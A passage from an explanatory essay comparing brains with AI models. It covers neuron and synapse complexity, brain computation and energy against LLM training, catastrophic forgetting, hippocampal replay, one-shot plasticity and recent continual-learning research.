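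Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors on the dendrites. These receptors let current through only if a chemical signal arrives while the surrounding voltage is already high, so neighbouring synapses strengthen each other's effect. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the neuron.

The researchers called their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that they had failed to find. It did. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a network with some of a neuron's general features. It adds up neighbouring inputs in groups, as a branch might, and has about 20 internal quantities that fade at different speeds, which give it a short memory. It imitated the same simulated neuron with less than a thousandth as many parameters:

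| Network imitating the neuron | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Layered network used by Beniaguev and colleagues | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Network with fading memory | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped by branch | 8,000 |

A plain threshold unit would need one weight for each of the simulated neuron's 1,278 input channels, so 8,000 parameters is only about six times as many. By this measure, the neuron is more complex than the textbook version, but by far less than a factor of a thousand. Most of the original network's size evidently came from using a type of network poorly suited to this task.

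Human neurons may be harder to imitate than those of rats. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which networks of the same size predicted a simulated human neuron less accurately than a simulated rat neuron. In other simulations, about 25 parts of a human neuron's dendrites could produce their own local pulses at the same time, compared with 14 in a rat's. But all such studies compare one model with another, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine. Nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron, which may do things the simulations leave out.

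### How much can a synapse store?

If a synapse were so unreliable that it could only be weak or strong, it would store one bit of information. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) measured the precision of synapses by comparing their sizes, since larger synapses are stronger and their size changes with experience. In electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, the researchers looked for places where one neuron's output fibre formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in size should reflect imprecision in the process that adjusts them.

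The sizes turned out to be nearly identical. The typical variation within a pair was only 8.3%, while synapses in general varied in size by a factor of 60. If two sizes count as different when an observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, each distinguishable size is about 17% larger than the one below, and the number of steps is

ln(60) ÷ ln(1.17) ≈ 26.

A synapse that can be any of 26 sizes can store log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. With 100 trillion such synapses, the brain could store 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes.

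The estimate rests on around 20 pairs of synapses from three rats. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues, who included Bartol, supported it for the same part of the hippocampus, getting 4.1 to 4.6 bits with a different statistical method. In a neighbouring region, however, Cailey Bromer and colleagues had found only about 2 bits in 2018, rising to 2.7 after they stimulated the synapses strongly.

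*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* raises a more serious doubt about whether a synapse stores more than one bit. In the visual cortex of a mouse, the sizes of synapses between neurons of one type fitted a switch between small and large, with continuous variation on top. When two synapses joined the same two neurons, their switches tended to agree but their continuous variations did not. Learning might control only the switch in these synapses, with the rest being random drift, in which case each would store about one bit.

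A brain also can't read a synapse as precisely as a microscope can. A pulse that arrives at a synapse often fails to release any chemical signal. Bartol and colleagues calculate that if one pulse in five succeeds, it takes about 580 pulses to average out the randomness to the observed precision, or almost ten minutes at one pulse a second. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* similarly distinguishes what an ideal observer could read from a synapse from what a network of neurons can store and recall. The total of 59 terabytes is therefore best treated as a generous upper limit for this number of synapses.

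### Cells and signals outside the wiring

About half of the brain's cells aren't neurons. Glia are the cells that support and feed neurons. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) puts the ratio of glia to neurons below one to one, though textbooks used to say it was ten to one. Astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, have fine branches that surround synapses, and one human astrocyte may touch as many as two million synapses. The calcium inside astrocytes rises and falls in response to nearby activity, and they can release chemicals that affect neurons, though they don't fire pulses as neurons do.

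In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues showed that astrocytes can take part in a decision. They put young zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. The fish tried harder for a while and then gave up. With each failed attempt, calcium built up in the astrocytes until they triggered neurons that stopped the swimming. When the researchers disabled the astrocytes, the fish were much less likely to give up.

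It's harder to say how much astrocytes add to what individual synapses do. Bartol and colleagues found that a synapse's size didn't depend on how close it was to an astrocyte. But their sample was small, and an astrocyte could change a synapse's behaviour without changing its size.

Neurons also influence one another without synapses. They release dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins that drift through the surrounding tissue and affect any cell with the right receptor. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The worm's complete wiring diagram, which researchers have had for decades, predicted the responses poorly, partly because some signals travelled outside the wiring.

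A list of synapses doesn't fully describe even a very small brain, because it leaves out chemical signals such as dopamine. But these signals are mostly slow and affect many cells at once, so they probably carry much less information than the synapses. Dopamine may be more like a setting that changes how a whole region works than like billions of additional connections.

### Mapping a cubic millimetre

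In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. The sample contained around 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Most connected pairs of neurons shared a single synapse, but a few shared 50 or so, and nobody knows why. The whole cortex has a volume of roughly half a litre, or 500,000 cubic millimetres, so if the sample is typical, it has about 75 trillion synapses. This suggests that the lower estimates of the number of synapses in the brain are closer to the truth.

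In 2025, a large collaboration called MICrONS published a similar map of a mouse's visual cortex, with over 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Before preparing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare what neurons did with how they were connected. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to be connected, even when they were far apart.

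These maps show that the brain's wiring has a lot of structure that a count of neurons leaves out. Each map records one brain at one moment, so it doesn't show how that structure arose.

The human map also shows how hard it is to decide which details matter. Its images take up 1.4 petabytes. If the only important facts are which neurons each synapse connects and how strong it is, a list of all 150 million synapses would fit into less than a gigabyte. This assumes 37 bits to identify a neuron, as in Zador's calculation for the genome, and 4.7 bits for the strength. The images are nearly two million times as large as the list. Either the brain uses some of that extra detail or almost all of it is irrelevant to what the tissue computes.

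### The transistor objection

Byrnes thinks much of the detail is irrelevant, and he compares the neuron to a transistor. Predicting exactly how current flows through a transistor requires a physical model with many parameters, but in a digital computer the transistor is just a switch. A neural network might need many layers to imitate its every fluctuation, but we would learn nothing from that about what the computer can do. Similarly, a neuron may be hard to imitate because it is a messy living cell, not because it performs a sophisticated calculation.

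Recent work on vision supports him. Ben Cowley and colleagues used recordings from macaque monkeys to model neurons in V4, a region of the visual cortex that responds to colours, textures and curves. Their model had 60 million variables. They then removed everything redundant and compressed the rest, much as software compresses a photograph. According to Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, a version with 10,000 variables performed nearly as well. This version was simple enough for the researchers to see that some of the neurons responded to small dots, which might help monkeys notice eyes.

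As with the imitation of the rat neuron, the first network that worked was enormous and a later one was thousands of times smaller, so the size of a successful imitation is a poor guide to the original's complexity. But V4 is one stage of vision, and predicting how its neurons respond to pictures is much easier than explaining how an animal learned to see.

The comparison with transistors has a weakness, though. Engineers design digital circuits so that only the difference between on and off matters. Neurons evolved without that constraint, so natural selection could keep a quirk of a dendrite if it happened to be useful. The analogy shows that complicated parts can do simple jobs, but we still need evidence about which jobs neurons do.

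One way to find out would be to test whether a neuron can do what a deep network does. Beniaguev and colleagues showed that a deep network can imitate a simulated rat neuron, which means the neuron's behaviour is complicated, but they didn't test whether it can do the work of such a network. They proposed teaching the simulated neuron to recognize handwritten digits by adjusting its synapses, but left this for later. It might be much harder than the imitation suggests, since only the synapses can change, while the properties equivalent to the network's deeper layers are fixed. In 2021 Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording trained a simplified tree of dendrites to tell two kinds of images apart, and it did better than a plain threshold unit. This is encouraging, but their tree left out most of what made the rat neuron hard to imitate.

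Another test is to build networks out of complicated units and see whether they perform better. Zador told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that it was an open question whether this would have any computational advantage. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, have begun to answer it. They built networks of artificial neurons with fading memory, keeping the total number of parameters the same but ranging from many simple neurons to a few complicated ones. They tested the networks on adding two spoken digits and on predicting the next character in text from Wikipedia.

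Networks in the middle did best on both tasks. With four times as many parameters for the text task, the best design had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each, up from 512 neurons with 15 each. This is some of the best evidence against a strong version of the transistor objection, because it shows that complexity inside a neuron can be worth the parameters it uses. The advantage may not carry over to the much larger networks behind chatbots, which have a different design.

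### How much computing does a brain do?

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations a computer would need to match the brain. His main method counts the pulses that arrive at synapses:

operations per second = synapses × pulses per second at each synapse × operations per pulse.

The low estimate assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, one pulse every ten seconds and one operation per pulse, which comes to 10¹³ operations a second. The high estimate assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, one pulse a second and 100 operations per pulse, which comes to 10¹⁷. Counting 100 operations per pulse allows for some of the complications in dendrites and synapses. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites a similar range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

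The imitations of the rat neuron give another way to calculate this. Suppose a computer runs one imitation for every neuron and updates it every millisecond, using two operations per parameter. Imitating all 86 billion neurons in the brain with the original network of 10 million parameters would take 1.7 × 10²¹ operations a second. Imitating only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex with the later network of 8,000 parameters would take 2.6 × 10¹⁷. The second figure leaves out the cerebellum, which is reasonable here because most of its neurons are tiny and have only a few inputs.

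At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years (about 950 million seconds). Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 40 times as many. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Companies seldom publish how many operations they used to train their newest models, but the number is probably higher.

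| How one estimates the brain's computing | Operations per second | Over 30 years | Grok 4's training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as many |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as many |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as many |
| Imitating the cortex, 8,000 parameters per neuron | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Twice as many |
| Imitating every neuron, 10 million parameters each | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1/3,000 as many |

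Unless the brain performs as much computation as the largest imitation implies, a company has already used more computation to train one model than a brain performs in 30 years. A lack of total computing power therefore doesn't explain the data gap. Byrnes's guess that one gaming graphics card could be enough also seems more plausible than it sounds, since such a card performs around 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is in the lower part of Carlsmith's range. Having enough computing power wouldn't guarantee that anyone could write the software.

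The comparison changes if we divide by the amount of language. By the middle estimate, the brain of a 20-year-old who has heard 200 million words has performed about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 3 × 10¹⁵ per word. Llama 3.1 used about 3 × 10¹² per word, a thousand times fewer. Much of what a brain does has nothing to do with language, so this exaggerates the difference. Still, a person may learn more from each word partly because the brain does far more work between one word and the next.

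### Twenty watts

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. Over an 18-year childhood this adds up to

20 watts × 158,000 hours ≈ 3,200 kilowatt-hours.

Young children's brains use somewhat more energy than adults' do, but not enough to change the comparison. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours of chip time, on chips that draw up to 700 watts. At full power, the chips would use about 22 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. The brains of about 6,800 children use that much while growing up. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 310 million kilowatt-hours, or as much as the brains of nearly 100,000 children use.

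The difference in energy use comes from the number of operations and the energy each one uses, and the relative importance of the two depends on how much computing the brain does. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, training Llama 3.1 took 67 times as many operations as a brain performs in 18 years, and each one used about 100 times as much energy as an operation in the brain. By the low estimate, an operation uses about the same energy in a chip as in a brain, but training the model took thousands of times as many operations. So the brain is remarkably efficient hardware only if a fair amount of its biological detail does useful computing. If Byrnes is right that little of it does, the way the brain learns explains more of its low energy use.

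A company also trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, while every child has to learn from the beginning. Even 100,000 childhoods' worth of energy is very little per person when divided among hundreds of millions of users. But copying a model doesn't make the training itself more efficient.

### Would a more complex brain need less data?

Complex neurons and precise synapses could help explain how people store so much and do so much with 20 watts, but they don't by themselves explain why children learn from so few words. A learner that can represent more possibilities also has more to rule out, as in the mushroom example. Extra complexity saves data only if it builds in assumptions that suit the task or improves how the learner changes with experience.

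No experiment described here has tested whether a complicated neuron needs less data than a simple one to reach the same score. Spieler and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network with suitable built-in features needs far fewer parameters, and the 2026 study compared networks with equal numbers of parameters. *Local processors* suggests ways dendrites could help a brain learn, for instance by keeping incoming signals apart from feedback about errors, but these proposals concern how synapses change, not how much a neuron can compute.

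The most direct evidence that cells other than neurons can speed up learning comes from astrocytes, a type of glial cell. In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard, Steven Goldman and colleagues transplanted human cells that develop into glia into the brains of newborn mice. By adulthood, many of the mice's astrocytes were human, and much larger than a mouse's own. These mice needed fewer trials than mice given mouse cells to learn to fear a tone that came before a shock and to find their way through a maze. Their neurons were still mouse neurons, but their synapses strengthened more readily after stimulation, which suggests that the human cells sped up learning by making the connections easier to change.

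## How does the brain learn something new without losing what it knew?

A synapse that changes easily can also lose what it stored before. Artificial networks have a severe form of this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When they train on something new, they tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. People keep learning all their lives, whereas companies freeze a model's weights before releasing it, partly because of this forgetting.

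### How a network forgets

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it has to judge whether an animal can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

answer = a × bird + b × small.

A robin is a small bird, so both inputs are 1. A penguin is a bird but isn't small, so its inputs are 1 and 0. The weights a and b start at 0. Training on an animal changes the weights of its active inputs by equal amounts until the answer is right.

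| Training | a | b | Answer for robin | Answer for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penguin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robin again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Penguin again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Training the network on the penguin makes its answer for the robin worse, because both animals use weight a. The network could store both facts with a = 0 and b = 1, but training on the penguin alone never moves b towards 1. If training alternates between the two animals, each round halves the remaining error, and after ten rounds the answer for the robin is about 0.999.

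McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly found the same thing in a larger network that had learned facts about plants and animals (*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, 1995). When they taught it only that penguins swim and can't fly, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals like penguins. When they mixed the new facts with the old ones, it learned more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

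People forget much less than such networks do. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned pairs of words such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", then a second list that paired "locomotive" with "banana". After learning the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a network a similar task in 1989. It lost almost all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second.

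Engineers can reduce forgetting by making a network use different weights for different items. But McClelland and his co-authors point out that the network then generalizes less, because what it learns about robins no longer carries over to sparrows. The overlap in weights that causes forgetting also lets a network learn about many things from one example.

### A fast memory and a slow one

McClelland and his co-authors proposed that the brain avoids this trade-off with two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, while the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates the pattern of cortical activity that an experience caused. Each reactivation slightly changes the synapses in the cortex, until the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. Reactivations of one memory alternate with reactivations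 of others and with new experiences, much as the robin alternates with the penguin.

*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) describes someone who meets a lion at a watering hole and needs to learn from that one encounter to avoid the place. The hippocampus can store the event immediately because it gives even similar experiences very different patterns of activity, so they interfere less with each other. Seeing the watering hole again reactivates part of the pattern, which brings back the rest, including the memory of the lion.

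Kumaran and colleagues give two reasons why a system like the cortex has to learn slowly. First, any single experience may be unrepresentative, and small changes let the system average over many experiences. Second, the best change to each connection depends on all the other connections, so the signals for improving each one are weak and noisy until the network has acquired some structure.

Much of the evidence for this theory comes from people with brain damage. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could hardly form new memories of events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but he remembered the distant past. Some other patients with such damage have lost 15 years of memories or more. People with this damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure while looking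 in a mirror.

Experiments on rats show that memories gradually come to depend less on the hippocampus. In 1992 Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats a shock in a chamber and later damaged their hippocampus. Rats operated on within a day showed no fear of the chamber, while those operated on weeks later remained afraid. The older memory survived better, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the difference.

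However, Kumaran and his co-authors revised the theory because later research showed that the cortex can absorb a new fact quickly if it fits what the learner already knows. This may help explain why two-year-olds in an earlier experiment remembered a new name better if they had already played with the object.

### Does replay give the brain more data?

In the early 1990s, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the hippocampus of rats. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterward, but not when it had slept before exploring. The hippocampus replays these sequences of firing about ten times as fast as the rat experienced them, during bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. According to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, rodents remember places much worse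 if researchers disrupt these ripples during sleep.

The sleeping brain may replay old and new memories at different times. *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025) tracked the pupils of mice, which sleep with their eyes open. During non-REM sleep, recent experiences mostly replayed while the pupils were small, and older ones while they were large. Disrupting ripples impaired memory of recent experiences when the pupils were small, but had no effect on behaviour when they were large. The experiment therefore doesn't show that replaying old memories protects them.

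The evidence in people is weaker. Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026), in *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, studied 25 people who practised a sequence of movements with short breaks. Those with more replay during the breaks improved more between practice periods, but this is only a correlation. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* describes a simulated network in which sleep rescued an old memory that a new one was overwriting. In people, however, Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, repeated the method of two influential studies and could not reproduce this protective effect.

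If the brain replays each experience many times, it resembles an AI model that makes several passes over its training text. Byrnes doesn't think replay adds much to people's data, because someone replaying a memory isn't paying attention to the outside world and so misses new data. This is a good objection for waking hours but not for sleep, when little new data is coming in anyway.

But a child could replay only a limited amount of speech. The speech model that Raviv's team trained on one child's recordings needed to repeat 25 to 30 days' worth of speech every day. That child heard about 27,000 words a day, or three hours of speech at 150 words a minute. Even at ten times normal speed, repeating 27 days of it would take eight hours. Each ripple lasts only about a tenth of a second, and ripples also replay other experiences, so a child probably needs far fewer repetitions than the model did.

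### Learning from a single event

In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when the neuron on one side repeatedly helps make the neuron on the other side fire. Laboratory versions of this rule usually require dozens of pairings, with the two neurons active within tens of milliseconds of each other. So the rule does not easily explain how an animal learns from a single event, or connects events that happen seconds apart.

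In 2017 neuroscientists reported a different rule in the hippocampus, which they called behavioural-timescale plasticity. They recorded from single neurons while mice ran laps on a treadmill. The neurons were silent at first. After a long electrical pulse, carried by calcium, occurred in a neuron's dendrites, the neuron fired on later laps whenever the mouse approached the place where the pulse had occurred. It had become a place cell, a neuron that responds to a particular location.

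When the pulse arose naturally, it took an average of 1.4 laps to create a place cell. The researchers could also create one by triggering the pulse themselves, usually on about five laps. The pulse strengthened synapses that had been active up to three seconds before it or two seconds after it. In slices of brain tissue, pairing synaptic activity with the pulse five times made the connections about three times as strong. In the researchers' model, an active synapse keeps a chemical trace for a second or so, and the pulse sends a signal through the whole cell that strengthens the synapses where the trace hasn't yet faded.

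A single event can be enough to change a neuron, but that event may not happen right away. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* found that silent neurons became place cells within a single lap, but only after the animal had run an average of about 23 laps.

The same kind of event can also change an existing memory. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* found that such an event strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones, so a place cell can come to represent a different location. This seems like it could cause the same forgetting that occurs in artificial networks.

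In *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated how a memory can survive such changes by following 2,511 neurons in ten mice that spent a week learning where to find rewards on a treadmill. About 35% of the first day's place cells represented the same location the next day, and only 6% did so every day for the whole week. But a group of stable cells grew as the mice learned, and its share of the active place cells nearly tripled in five days.

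Even the stable cells responded weakly at the start of each day, until another calcium pulse restored their full response. The researchers conclude that the hippocampus preserves a memory mainly by making certain neurons more likely to relearn the same thing, rather than by fixing the strength of their synapses. An artificial network has no such mechanism, because everything it has learned is in its weights. The researchers studied only one part of the hippocampus, which may not be typical of the brain.

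Other parts of the brain can also learn quickly. *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* links learning from a single experience to synapses in the striatum, a region involved in habits and movement. A handful of pulses can strengthen a connection there.

### How quickly can a mouse learn?

In a typical laboratory task, a mouse often needs thousands of trials to learn to choose between two responses. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave mice a more natural problem. They connected a cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water a drop at a time. Ten thirsty mice could come and go freely for seven hours.

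All ten mice found the water within about half an hour. The direct route requires six correct decisions in a row, each among three options, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences. Choosing the right one takes log₂(729) ≈ 9.5 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two responses. The mice learned the route after about ten rewards. Rosenberg's team calculates that this is about 1,000 times as fast as learning in the standard tasks. At least five of the mice improved suddenly, as if they had understood something about the maze.

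The researchers also checked whether the mice were just following their own scent. They turned the maze around so that any scent trail would lead to the wrong place. Three of the four mice tested still went to the water before visiting the wrong place.

A mouse that earned ten rewards had far more than ten pieces of data, because it made around 2,000 decisions an hour in the maze and could learn the layout from all of them, whether or not it found water. Mice are also likely to be good at tunnels because they burrow. The enormous difference between the two tasks shows how much an animal's apparent efficiency depends on whether the task suits it.

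A recent experiment with a similar maze casts doubt on the usual account of how mice learn so quickly. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, tested mutant mice that lacked both the neocortex and the hippocampus. The mutants explored less efficiently, so they took longer to start improving, but they still learned the route and remembered it for weeks. This shows that a mouse can learn quickly and remember for a long time without the two systems in McClelland's theory. It doesn't prove that ordinary mice learn mazes without a hippocampus, because other parts of the mutants' brains may have developed differently to compensate for the lifelong absence.

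How much an animal learns from an example can also depend on how long it has waited since the last one. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone preceded a drop of sugar water. The interval between a reward and the next tone varied between groups. The last column below is this interval multiplied by the number of trials the mice needed to learn.

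| Interval | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 17 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

Mice that got a tenth as many examples learned just as much in the same time. Dopamine release in response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with the one-minute interval and after 3.6 with the ten-minute one. Burke and his colleagues also found that mice needed a third as many shocks to learn a warning signal when the shocks came three times as far apart.

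In standard theories of reward learning, each pairing of a tone and a reward teaches the animal something, so more pairings in the same period should teach it more. Burke's team explains the result with a model in which the brain looks back after each reward for what came before it, and learns more from rarer rewards. Someone counting examples could conclude that one group of mice was ten times as sample-efficient as another, although their brains were alike.

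The time between examples normally has no effect on how an AI model learns. This could be an important difference from the brain, since the words a child hears are spread over years. But the mice learned about tones, sugar water and shocks, so it isn't clear whether anything similar applies to language.

### Backpropagation and the brain

Gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Backpropagation is the method that computes this. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two weights in a row:

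output = w₂ × (w₁ × 1).

If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, the output is 6. Increasing w₂ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, while increasing w₁ by 0.01 raises it by 0.03, because w₂ multiplies the change. The computer therefore needs the value of w₂ to calculate how much to adjust w₁. In a large network, it starts with the error at the output and works backwards through every layer, multiplying by the weights.

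A synapse in the brain can respond to nearby chemicals, to its neighbours and to the firing of its own neuron, but it has no obvious way to detect the strength of a synapse several cells further on. *UC San Diego's Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* calls this the credit assignment problem and compares synapses to ants that each do a job without knowing the colony's goals. Because of this limit, backpropagation needs mirror-image connections, which the brain seems to lack.

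In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that an artificial network can learn even when error signals travel back through fixed random connections. The brain may therefore use some approximation of backpropagation that doesn't require feedback connections to mirror the forward ones exactly.

Some neurons in the brain receive information about errors. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* reviews evidence that climbing fibres, a type of nerve fibre, carry such signals to the cerebellum. But signalling to a cell that a movement went wrong is simpler than working out how thousands of synapses in earlier layers contributed to the mistake.

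The brain also uses different rules to strengthen synapses on different parts of the same neuron. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) watched individual synapses in the cortex of mice as the mice learned. On the upper dendrites, which reach towards the brain's surface, a synapse tended to strengthen if it was active at the same time as its neighbours. On the dendrites near the base of the cell, it strengthened if it was active when the neuron itself fired. Preventing the neuron from firing reduced the strengthening near the base but not on the upper dendrites.

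A single neuron therefore follows at least two learning rules. This might help the brain with credit assignment, since different dendrites could learn from different kinds of information. But Wright and his co-authors observed which synapses changed and did not test whether these rules require less data than a single rule would.

The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, but that isn't evidence that its learning rule is better. Backpropagation calculates exactly how each weight affects the error, while a synapse has only local information. Other things being equal, we should expect the brain's learning rule to need more examples. If children learn more from less data, the reason could be their priors, their choice of what to attend to, or the combination of a fast memory with a slow one.

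However, backpropagation only shows which small change would help, not how to make a large change after one experience without damaging other knowledge. The hippocampus does make large changes, so the brain could have an advantage there even if its information about errors is much poorer. Byrnes lists continual learning (learning new things without losing old ones) among his reasons for rejecting the idea that a brain is just an enormous language model.

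### How frozen models remember

Developers partly make up for a released model's fixed weights by letting it write notes or search a collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in the documents and adds them to the prompt.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested how much a model can learn from its own notes. After each task, the system turned feedback into short written lessons and looked them up for similar tasks. When told only whether an attempt had succeeded, it had a success rate 1.6 times that of a system with a fixed collection of documents. When it also received the correct solution after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the other system's, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the other system never solved. The notes also helped other models, which is an advantage over human memories.

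*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* suggests that the brain does something similar. In its simulations, the hippocampus stores the gist of an event and any surprising details, and the cortex fills in the rest. These reconstructions also gradually train the cortex, whereas a frozen model's weights don't change when it uses its notes. The model can keep a perfect record of every session without improving its underlying skill, which is almost the opposite of HM, who could improve a skill through practice but couldn't remember the practice sessions.

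Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* compares in-context learning to human working memory and changes in weights to long-term memory. Jake Russin and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 tasks that involved combining familiar ideas. After learning about colours and animals separately, it could identify a new combination, such as a green giraffe. In-context learning emerged from this long period of slow learning. Ellie Pavlick, one of the researchers, compares the network to a person who has learned a hundred board games and can quickly pick up another.

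The researchers also found a trade-off between learning quickly and remembering. The network was more likely to remember difficult tasks, because it made more errors on them and errors cause the weights to change. When it could work out the answer from context, it made few errors and retained little. People show a similar pattern. This suggests that better in-context learning won't necessarily produce lasting knowledge and could even hinder it.

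### Changing the weights after release

Companies have practical reasons to avoid updating a model continually. *Learning on the Job* lists the cost of the equipment, the risk of forgetting and the need to repeat safety tests after every change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the tests as the biggest obstacle, because their results apply only to the exact weights tested.

*CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that language models forget more of their old knowledge as they get larger, and describes two common remedies. Rehearsal, the machine counterpart of replay in the brain, mixes old examples or text generated by the model itself into the new training data. Low-rank updating allows the weights to change only in a limited number of coordinated ways.

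*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught twenty facts, one after another, to models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. With every training method, the models used a fact better when they had seen it expressed in varied ways instead of repeated word for word. When a model later stopped giving the right answer, it sometimes still assigned the fact a higher probability than before learning it. Some of what looks like forgetting may therefore be a failure to use information that remains in the weights.

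Test-time training lets a model change its weights while it processes a text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that kept learning to predict the next token of a long text, which compressed the text into its weights. The researchers used meta-learning to find starting weights suited to this. The 3-billion-parameter model benefited from longer texts as much as a standard model that can access every earlier token, and it ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. But it first needed 164 billion tokens of training, more than a thousand times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. The method reduces the computation needed to process long texts, which is a different problem from retaining a skill for years.

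*Nested Learning* (2025) comes closer to the theory of fast and slow memory. It treats a model as a set of learning systems that update at different rates, so some parts can adapt quickly while others preserve older knowledge. Hope, a model built this way, got better results in continual learning and in reasoning over long texts. *Nested Learning* describes forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity, because a network has to make room for new information. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the network in the robin example had enough room for both facts and forgot only because of the order in which it learned them.

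*In-Cell Learning* tries to avoid repeated testing. It starts with a compressed model that stores each weight as one of a few possible values, then restricts later learning so that the released file stays the same. The paper proves that training can't move the weights outside the permitted range. This lets people track which version has been tested, but the model's behaviour can still change while the file stays the same. A model that has learned something useful will respond differently in at least some situations, and the original tests can't show whether all of those differences are safe.

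## Can larger models, more computation or better algorithms close the gap?

Larger language models learn more from each token than smaller ones. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses or more, while *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that the most capable models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, people might need less data simply because their brains are bigger. Patel rejects this explanation with a calculation based on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on.

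### Where the loss comes from

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models while developing Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

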